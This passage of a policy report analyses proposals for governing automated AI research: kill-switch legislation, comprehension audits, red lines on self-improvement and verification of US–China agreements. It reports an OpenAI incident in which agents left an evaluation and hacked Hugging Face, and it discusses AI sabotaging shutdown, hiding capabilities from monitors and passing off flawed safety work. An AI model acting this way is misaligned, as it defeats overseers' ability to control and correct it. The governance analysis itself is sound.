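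METR's estimate of 1.9 would have put Anthropic on the first step in November 2026, close to the second. The OpenAI incident in which staff stopped an agent's run within three hours would have led to an inspection rather than an emergency order, because the danger had passed. A very fast acceleration with no accident would never get beyond the third step. Some people would consider that a serious gap, but closing it would mean letting officials suspend a model because of an uncertain estimate.

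### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal for emergency orders is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. They were responding to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year, but it was still a proposal in November.

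The sponsors' text, dated 13 July, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. It would apply to any company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Outside structured testing, any of these events would count:

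- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate and could require anything up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Anthropic earned that much in less than three hours in the third quarter of 2026. The Secretary could also ask the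 Attorney General to sue.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for orders, so it offers companies less protection than ARI's 72-hour design.

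The definition of an incident is very broad in places, because it sets no minimum harm for concealment or for pursuing an unintended goal. In August 2026, Anthropic's automated checks blocked more than 20,000 agent actions. If one in a thousand of those involved an unintended goal, the Secretary could have had grounds for an order about 20 times that month. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on the Secretary's power.

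The bill may be too narrow in other places. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how the Hugging Face attack began when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of security evaluations. OpenAI could argue that the attack fell under the testing exception, although the government could reply that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. The bill would also not cover a developer that kept all its models internal, unless the Secretary changed the definition of a covered company, as the bill allows. A research speedup, however large, is not a covered incident.

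### Politics, poor data and delay

Governments could use emergency powers for political ends. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except one it favours. Under the Kill Switch Act, one political appointee makes the finding, issues the order and decides the first appeal. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the same published thresholds for every company, a written finding and quick court approval. An administration could still ignore a favoured company's alarms, so legislators would also need to see the cases in which officials decided not to act.

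Any threshold depends on good data, and CSET found existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research. This is a good reason not to base a shutdown on a speedup estimate, but a much weaker objection to monthly reports, which would improve the data. The Institute for Progress adds that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree reach a compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever double the pace of research loses little by agreeing to act if it does.

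Shutdown orders could also disrupt businesses that depend on a model, as TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as switching customers to an earlier version. Pausing a company's internal research agents would be less disruptive because customers do not depend on them directly.

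The government may respond too slowly. If research at a company accelerates at the start of a quarter and the company files its report a month after the quarter ends, inspectors who arrive ten days later will come more than four months after the acceleration began. At double the old pace, the company would by then have made more than eight months' worth of progress. Company staff could warn officials within days, and officials could save more time by drafting orders and rehearsing decisions in advance. For incidents that last only a few hours, the government can do little except check beforehand that the company can stop its own agents.

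## Limits and bans on automated training of successors

Some proposals would restrict automated research in advance, rather than by emergency order after something has gone wrong. The mildest would let a company continue if it meets certain conditions, and the strictest would forbid the work until a regulator approves it.

### Safeguards and reserved decisions

In April 2025, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, published the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries. They recommended four safeguards:

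- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even when AI does most of the work.
- Developers should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- Developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
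- Developers should protect their critical software from theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems.

The safeguards on understanding and compute should be ready by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. A company reaches that point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. OpenAI may be close, judging by its November survey, in which the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team for frontier agents.

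The safeguards on disclosure and theft should instead be ready before agents can rapidly become capable of killing tens of millions of people or disrupting key government institutions. "Rapidly" means within about a year, with less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers and help from only a handful of people with general technical skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach this level.

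The paper also describes both thresholds as "not triggers for action", so a developer that crossed one unprepared would not have to stop. But it warns that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A developer that started when the paper appeared would therefore not be ready until after April 2027.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which reserves certain decisions for people, such as approving a costly training run, however good the safeguards on agents are. California law would hold a company to a list of such decisions if its safety framework included one. The rule would still depend on people exercising real judgement, and companies would have to test for that separately.

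### Comprehension audits

A person can approve an agent's work without understanding it. Anthropic's definition of work that AI "leads" requires someone to supervise and approve the output, but not to be able to explain it. To address this, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The work could continue only if those people understood it.

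An audit would run as follows:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge spend months inside the company, with access to its code, documents and plans.
2. They choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a change to the training recipe or an optimisation of a system. They pick some at random and others because records suggest that nobody looked at the work closely.
3. They study the contribution and prepare questions without telling the team.
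4. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to learn what it should already have known.
5. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains the work. Its members may use software to find and display things, but not to produce answers.
6. The auditors grade the team's understanding and write a report, which the team can appeal.

For each question about the design, the software's behavior or the reasons for the team's main choices, the team needs at least one member who can answer it. The standard is lower for results, where members need to know the findings and have examined them carefully. Nobody has to explain a trained model's behavior beyond what the industry already understands. The auditors judge only what people knew when they approved the work.

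If the team failed the audit, it would stop developing the contribution, and the company would pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirmed that the team had closed the gap. Failing an audit of a training recipe could hold up an entire model. For a smaller gap, the team would receive a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected systems. Postponing the meeting indefinitely would put the work on hold, and an appeal would not lift the restrictions. The company could not discipline individuals for a poor result.

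A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If teams did not understand 25% of their contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. But a single failure is weak evidence of a widespread problem, since 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even at the 5% rate. Auditors would need several quarters of results, or other signs of trouble, to distinguish a company with a 25% failure rate from one with a 5% rate.

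The meetings would take little of the company's time. If four people attended 17 ninety-minute meetings a quarter, they would spend a total of 102 hours, about two and a half weeks of one person's time. The auditors' preparation would take much longer.

No frontier developer has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which failure has no binding consequences. They also acknowledge that auditors who rely on a company's permission may hesitate to fail it, a problem that already came up in METR's work at Anthropic. A team could also pass an audit by perfectly explaining a dangerous experiment. The audits would still indirectly limit the speed of research, because agents could not produce important work faster than people could understand it.

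### Red lines

A red line forbids something outright instead of setting conditions for it. Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues describe the rule as also covering the improvement of other AI systems. Without that broader scope, an agent could arguably train a successor without breaking the rule, because a successor is usually a separate model.

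The rule requires assistance as well as approval, but it is unclear how much of either is enough. A researcher who sets a goal and a compute budget has arguably given both. OpenAI could argue that its largely automated training of experimental models did not cross the red line, because people still directed the experiments. Bodkin and colleagues reply that approval without understanding is meaningless. They would keep the red line in force until a developer had a strong safety case for working without human oversight.

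Many researchers doubt that anyone can define a useful red line for automated research. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it is from the intelligence explosion people fear. For example, a ban on agents launching training runs above a certain size would be fairly easy to check, but a company might make the same progress through thousands of smaller runs.

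A cap is a softer alternative to a ban. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would give the state the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input".

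### Voluntary pacing

Pacing limits how fast AI advances but leaves companies free to choose their research methods. Dario Amodei argued for pacing in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the essay proposed capability checkpoints. Under such plans, companies pause or add safeguards once their models reach an agreed level of capability. Jakub Pachocki's plan for common limits at OpenAI and its rivals is based on the same reasoning.

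"Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. The signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists, wanted the means to slow or stop this development to exist, but did not ask anyone to use them now. Whitesides's bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the statement by having the federal government track self-improvement without limiting it.

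Neither text requires a company to slow down. Anthropic does not intend to do so alone, and its rivals have the same reason to wait for one another. The California State Senate reported that the legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have called for an industry-wide safety pact. They want companies to act immediately instead of racing while governments catch up.

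A pact between companies could take effect sooner than a statute, but a company that broke the pact might face no penalty. Companies would also have to agree on how to measure a checkpoint, and they do not yet report comparable figures. In the US, an agreement between competitors to delay their products could raise antitrust problems, so even a voluntary pact might need the government's help.

### Bills in Congress and California

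Legislators have proposed four main restrictions with legal force. None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively improve themselves, or change their own objectives or controls | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | Planned in late September |
| Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; until a regulator has set rules for the rest | Introduced in September |
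| Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | The share of compute for self-improvement, and the use of new models to train others | No end date, with quarterly reviews | Introduced on 7 December |
| McNerney's moratorium (California) | Development of recursive self-improvement | Temporarily | Introduced on 7 December |

Representative Ro Khanna's proposal targets the automated training of successors most directly, by banning AI self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna shared before introducing the bill. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties. The agency could approve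 self-improvement once safeguards existed, so the ban would in time become a licensing system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose permanently banning superintelligence, regardless of how developers build it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

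The permanent ban would still allow an agent to train a successor that is less than superintelligent. The temporary pause would prevent this, but it would also stop people from developing advanced models, even if they used no AI to do so.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may also be too broad, because current models already match people at many kinds of cognitive work. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

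California's bills are the most recent. State Senator Josh Becker's bill would apply to the five developers moving fastest. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide compute between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would cap the share of compute a developer could devote to self-improvement and make it wait before using a new model to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter.

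The same outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a more conditional power. If AI were accelerating fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, the Office could restrict the automation of research, delay the internal deployment of new models or make developers devote part of their compute to reducing risk. Unlike standing limits, which would apply from the start, conditional limits would require the state to measure acceleration first, which has proved difficult even for METR.

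A cap on the share of compute would also allow the amount to grow. If the cap were 20% and a company tripled its total compute in a year, it could legally triple the compute it uses for self-improvement. To keep the amount constant, the Office would have to cut the cap to less than 7%. The waiting period would have a more predictable effect. If a company finished a model every three months, a three-month wait would keep its research agents one generation behind its newest model. That would weaken the feedback loop but not stop it, and would give staff time to test each model first.

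KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package from state senators, including Jerry McNerney, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. The San Francisco Focal reports that one of McNerney's bills would have outside evaluators oversee AI development continuously.

These bills have considerable political support. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors Becker's bill and sued OpenAI in November for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its tests. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January. But the bills are at the start of the legislative process, and their definitions may change.

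### Three test cases

Three cases show how much depends on those definitions. In the first, a model writes the code for training its successor, and people review the code before using it. In the second, an unsupervised agent makes training faster by rewriting the low-level code that runs on AI chips. In the third, an agent chooses the successor's architecture and launches the training run after staff set only a general goal and a compute budget.

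The table gives the most likely verdict on each case, assuming that a large developer does the work and that McNerney's moratorium uses the same definition of self-improvement as Newsom's recommendations.

| Proposal | Reviewed training code | Unsupervised chip code | Agent designs and launches the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four safeguards | Allowed, if staff understand the safety-critical details | Allowed, if staff could detect misuse of compute | Contrary to the recommendations |
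| Reserved decisions | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if large training runs are on the list |
| Comprehension audits | Allowed, if the team can explain the code | Stopped if audited | Stopped if audited |
| 2024 red line | Allowed | Forbidden, if faster code counts as improvement | Forbidden, unless a goal and a budget count as approval and assistance |
| Amodei's checkpoints | Allowed below the agreed level | Allowed below the agreed level | Allowed below the agreed level |
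| Khanna | Probably allowed | Unclear | Forbidden until the agency approves |
| Sanders and Casar | Forbidden during the pause | Forbidden during the pause | Forbidden during the pause |
| Becker | Allowed within the limits | Allowed within the limits | Allowed within the limits |
| McNerney | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden, unless a goal and a budget count as human input |

AI-written training code that people have reviewed is the easiest case. Only the Sanders and Casar pause clearly forbids it, and that pause would also forbid training code written entirely by people.

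The chip code is much harder to classify. Faster code makes every later training run cheaper, so it contributes to self-improvement, but the agent neither designs nor starts a successor. A comprehension audit avoids that problem of definition, because auditors would treat the optimisation as a contribution, ask the responsible staff how it worked, and fail them if nobody knew. But they would examine it only if they selected it from all the company's other work.

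Most of the proposals would forbid the third case, but a small change could lead several to allow it. Suppose a manager glances at the agent's design for ten seconds and approves it. The company has then followed its list of reserved decisions and can argue that the run had human approval and human input. The comprehension audit would still stop the work, because the manager could not explain the architecture. The run would also go against the first of the four safeguards if nobody understood its safety-critical details. Becker's bill would treat the run the same way with or without the manager, because it limits compute and timing regardless of who made the decision.

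### Objections and replies

Critics object that bans would cover ordinary coding tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so a law against using AI to improve AI would stop most of their work. Legislators can avoid this by restricting specific acts, such as launching a large training run without approval. This narrower rule is easier to obey but easier to evade, as the case of the ten-second approval shows. Becker's bill makes evasion harder by limiting how much automated research a company does, but officials would still have to decide which compute counts as self-improvement so that a company couldn't relabel the work as ordinary software engineering.

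Another objection is that human approval would become a formality, and public software projects offer some evidence that it could. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But by June 2026 reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes that AI had helped to write.

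The number of comments is a rough measure of attention. Reviewers might comment less because the code has improved or because AI tools have already caught the obvious mistakes, and frontier developers may work differently from public projects. Still, a law that required only a formal review would not have detected the drop in comments. Supporters of comprehension audits would test what reviewers know instead of counting their approvals. This is a good solution if the auditors are independent and have time to ask more than routine questions.

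Research could also move to a place without such limits. A company might shift its training from California to Texas, or lose its lead to a Chinese developer that faced no restriction. California could reduce the first risk by applying its limits to a company's total compute, wherever the machines are, though companies might challenge the state's power to do so. Both federal proposals would have the US seek international agreements, and Khanna's adds targeted export controls. Whether countries could check each other's compliance is a harder question.

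Bodkin and colleagues argue that dangerous self-improvement needs frontier models, enormous compute and large datasets, which only a few companies have. This makes sudden relocation less likely, but it does not address the risk from a smaller rival inside the same country. A startup called Recursive openly pursues fully automated self-improvement while acknowledging that making it safe is an unsolved problem. Becker's bill might not cover such a company until it became one of the five fastest, and the state would also need to measure companies outside the five to know when that had happened.

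The objection about safety research is the hardest to answer. A strict ban on AI improving AI could forbid work like Anthropic's April experiment, in which agents outperformed two human researchers on an alignment problem. Legislators could exempt safety research, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research. Under Becker's bill, independent evaluators would have to check how a company had distinguished safety research from product improvement.

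Comprehension audits would let agents do safety research, but would hold it to the same standard as other research. Anthropic's researchers would have had to explain how the agents' best methods worked and how they had checked the results. The audits would slow some useful research, but they would also make it harder for a misaligned agent to pass off a flawed safety result as sound, because someone would have to understand the result before the company relied on it.

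## Verifying an international agreement

A country that limited automated research on its own could fall behind one that did not, so neither the US nor China is likely to accept limits without proof that the other is keeping to them. Most work on providing that proof concerns large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and much automated research is smaller than that.

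### Why research is harder to check than training

A frontier training run occupies a large building full of chips for months and uses so much electricity that other countries can notice it. An experiment can be far smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² computing operations in 7.3 days but would take two years to perform 10²⁴. A company could therefore run 100 experiments of 10²² operations with the compute of one 10²⁴ run, and no single experiment would stand out.

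Research agents also run on the same chips as commercial services, so a chip can answer a customer's question and, a second later, help an agent design a training method. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, write that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this mattered less because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI much. That reason no longer holds, because a year later Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

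Algorithms are the hardest thing to track. Copying a training method leaves the original in place, whereas diverting uranium leaves a gap in a country's stocks. A researcher may also be able to memorise the method. New methods also weaken any limit based on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year, and the same hundredfold drop would take just over two years.

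### 10,000 agents that look like customers

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how ordinary a huge research project can look. From the totals in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the average for each agent was:

130 billion tokens ÷ (10,000 agents × 88 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens per second

This is about 30 words a second, a normal speed for a commercial chatbot or coding agent. The true speed was probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI moved some agents to the problem partway through. An inspector who saw one of these streams without reading it could not tell it from a customer's stream. These agents were doing mathematics, but agents developing a better training algorithm could produce text at the same speed.

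The total volume is easier to notice, though not as easy as it might seem. Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would have cost about $6.5 million. Anthropic earned roughly $680 million in an average 88-hour period in the third quarter of 2026, so the Navier–Stokes work would equal about 1% of a large provider's sales over that time. An inspector could find such a project by comparing the tokens a company produced with the tokens it sold, but not by watching for a sudden rise in traffic.

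An inspector could also check the purpose of the work by reading a random sample of streams. If 1% of a company's streams were research, a sample of 300 would include at least one research stream 95% of the time. But this would expose the company's ideas and its customers' private messages to a foreign inspector.

The agents' connections may reveal automated research without anyone reading the agents' work. OpenAI's agents sent one another 2.7 million messages, or about one per agent every 20 minutes, while most customers' sessions don't need to communicate with each other. Agents that do AI research also need access to chips that can run experiments to test their ideas. Traffic between a large group of agents and a training cluster would be a strong sign of automated research. A company could hide the link by having people carry the results between the two, but that would slow the work down.

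### What each method can prove

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that it has no undeclared uses.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals to a rival | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips a country has declared, and where they are | Its computing power, including chips it obtained despite export controls | Leave chips off the register |
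| Declared data centres | That known sites contain the declared clusters | Targets for spying or sabotage | Spread chips over many small sites |
| Classification of workloads | Whether chips are training models or running them | How a company divides its compute, or even its training methods | Disguise one large job as several small ones |
| On-site inspectors | That equipment and records match the declarations | Security arrangements, and possibly code | Move or delete files before a visit |
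| Staff interviews | Whether researchers give consistent accounts | Who the key researchers are and what they know | Coach staff, or tell very few people |
| Whistleblowers | That a particular violation took place | Whatever the whistleblower discloses | Choose loyal staff and threaten the rest |
| National intelligence | That a large secret site or project exists | Little about the inspecting country unless it has to reveal its sources | Use small sites and avoid electronic communication |

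A registry starts with existing chips. MIRI's draft treaty would give each country 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. The country would report each chip's location, type and, where possible, serial number to an international technical body, update this register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, although China is developing its own supply chain.

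Intelligence agencies can help check that the register is complete. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The researchers are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These detection limits are low enough to verify a ban on frontier training runs but too high to verify a ban on small experiments.

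Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, compares two kinds of workload record. In a simple record, the operator lists each job's size, model and project, and whether it involves training. Such a record is easy to falsify, because an operator can make one workload look like several. A detailed record contains everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data and the model's intermediate versions. Inspectors can rerun part of the training and compare the results, but they would then have the company's training recipe. Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns on small computing clusters that both countries have secured, so that neither can copy the contents.

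Physical limits can make classification simpler. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables in a data centre meant only to serve customers. This would prevent large-scale training there but would not stop research agents, which only need to run a finished model.

Sensors could check a data centre's power use against the work its operator had declared. But if the measurements were off by 1% in a centre with 100,000 H100s, the operator could use 1,000 of them secretly. By MIRI's figures, those chips could complete a 10²²-operation experiment in under three hours and a 10²⁴-operation run in about 12 days.

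On-site inspection has the best-known precedent, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let the US and the Soviet Union monitor former missile factories for up to thirteen years. Inspectors at the gates could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them. They could stay outside the factory because a missile is too large to remove unnoticed. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its power, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think verification would probably also require cameras, people or special hardware inside. Even then, an employee could memorise a new algorithm and take it elsewhere.

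### Why automation weakens the human methods

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal small experiments that sensors miss. Interviews are also practical because there are few top researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Under the treaty they propose, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

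These methods depend on how many people know about a violation, and automation reduces that number. Suppose each person in a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. If agents replace all but 10 of them, the chance falls to 18%. Inspectors could search the agents' records, but the people running the project could delete those records or instruct the agents not to keep any.

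The verification methods that rely on people are the ones governments could use soonest. Baker and colleagues find that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, while countries could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers solve several open problems. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years a reasonable estimate for developing secure monitoring features in chips. By then, research teams may be much smaller, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

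### MIRI's draft treaty

Earlier proposals focused on hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed prohibiting dangerous AI by limiting the compute available to develop it. MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement would also limit research, because better algorithms would otherwise let capabilities rise under a fixed compute cap.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones above that limit until the coalition lifted the ban, potentially decades later.

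The research limits would cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train models across scattered, unmonitored sites
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international office would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general one.

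The draft would make a prohibited experiment illegal whether a person or an agent ran it, so it does not need a separate rule for automated research. To catch violations, the US and China would place auditors in high-risk organisations. These auditors would represent governments, unlike the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have invited. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research, even if inspectors had missed the experiments behind it. A country could avoid this check by using its new algorithms only at secret sites.

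If one country suspected another of violating the agreement, it could request a "challenge inspection". The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, other countries could watch the site and search people leaving it. Those 24 hours might be long enough to erase the records of a small research project, but not to move a large number of chips.

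A bigger weakness in the approval procedure is that either the US or China could veto an inspection of itself. Every member of an executive council would have to agree to the inspection, and those two countries would be the council's first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as its model, avoids this problem because an inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A veto would still arouse suspicion, and Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

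Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the US lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that these harms are smaller than the risk of human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is remote would find the plan hard to justify. Delay would also weaken the plan, because every improvement in existing models makes it harder to control research by limiting new training.

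### The "AI 2040" plan

The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040" plan would let AI research continue under a US–Chinese agreement to control its pace. It would divide data centres into commercial centres, which could run only approved models, and research centres, which could also train models and run experiments. AI agents doing AI research would have to work in the research centres. Inspectors would then have less need to judge the purpose of every stream in a commercial centre, because agents there would have no large cluster for testing their ideas. A customer could still ask a commercial model for ideas and test them on a few hidden chips.

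The plan sets out several possible rules for what outsiders may learn about the research centres. The preferred option is total research transparency, and one alternative is filtered transparency.

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the research | The public, almost immediately | Researchers, and American and Chinese auditors, inside a guarded site |
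| What can leave | Nearly all code, results and documents, but not the models' weights | Reports that both governments approve, weights for commercial centres, and the researchers themselves |
| Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks | About 67% | About 47% |
| Main weakness | Secret projects can copy new methods | A small group has to spot every mistake and violation |

Under total transparency, American and Chinese monitors would make sure that companies logged their work honestly. Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre, run experiments on the latest models or have an AI system search the logs. Only about one megabyte of data could leave the centre each second, and the public would receive a copy of all of it. A thief would need about 12 days to send out a one-terabyte model using the whole connection, or more than three years using only 1% of it to hide the theft.

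The strongest argument for this design is that far more people would look for violations. A company might learn how to deceive a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict what thousands of outside researchers would search for. Openness would also reduce the incentive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor it. A company might abandon readable reasoning to get ahead of its rivals, but it would gain little if they could copy the new method at once.

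Filtered transparency would keep more information from secret projects than openness would, although people who left could still remember algorithms. By the plan's very rough estimates, the difference is only 20 percentage points. A third design would keep researchers and auditors inside the site and might reduce leaks to 14%, but outsiders would have to trust the auditors almost completely. The AI Futures Project prefers openness because it thinks bad regulation is more dangerous than secret projects.

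MIRI's argument about algorithms counts against total transparency. Each published improvement would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Total transparency therefore depends on both good monitoring of chips and a firm limit on the pace of algorithmic progress. If the limit failed, the public logs would help anyone outside the agreement catch up.

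According to the plan itself, leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose total transparency because it would reveal the companies' methods to competitors. It could also give companies another reason to avoid safety tests that might embarrass them. Companies and officials would accept filtered transparency more easily, and governments could expand what the reports contain as they gained confidence in the monitoring. Filtered reports therefore seem a more plausible starting point, although they would give up much of the public scrutiny that makes total transparency attractive.

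### Where diplomacy stands

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced no agreement to limit automated research or inspect each other's data centres. Before the two countries' September talks, the Center for American Progress urged officials to discuss slowing frontier development in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At the White House summit that month, Xi Jinping called for safeguards while Donald Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

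The US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which described their summit as producing no major breakthroughs. They also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Trump uses the phrase for AI in general, whereas MIRI uses it for systems much smarter than people. A treaty on "superintelligence" would therefore need to define the word before anyone could verify compliance.

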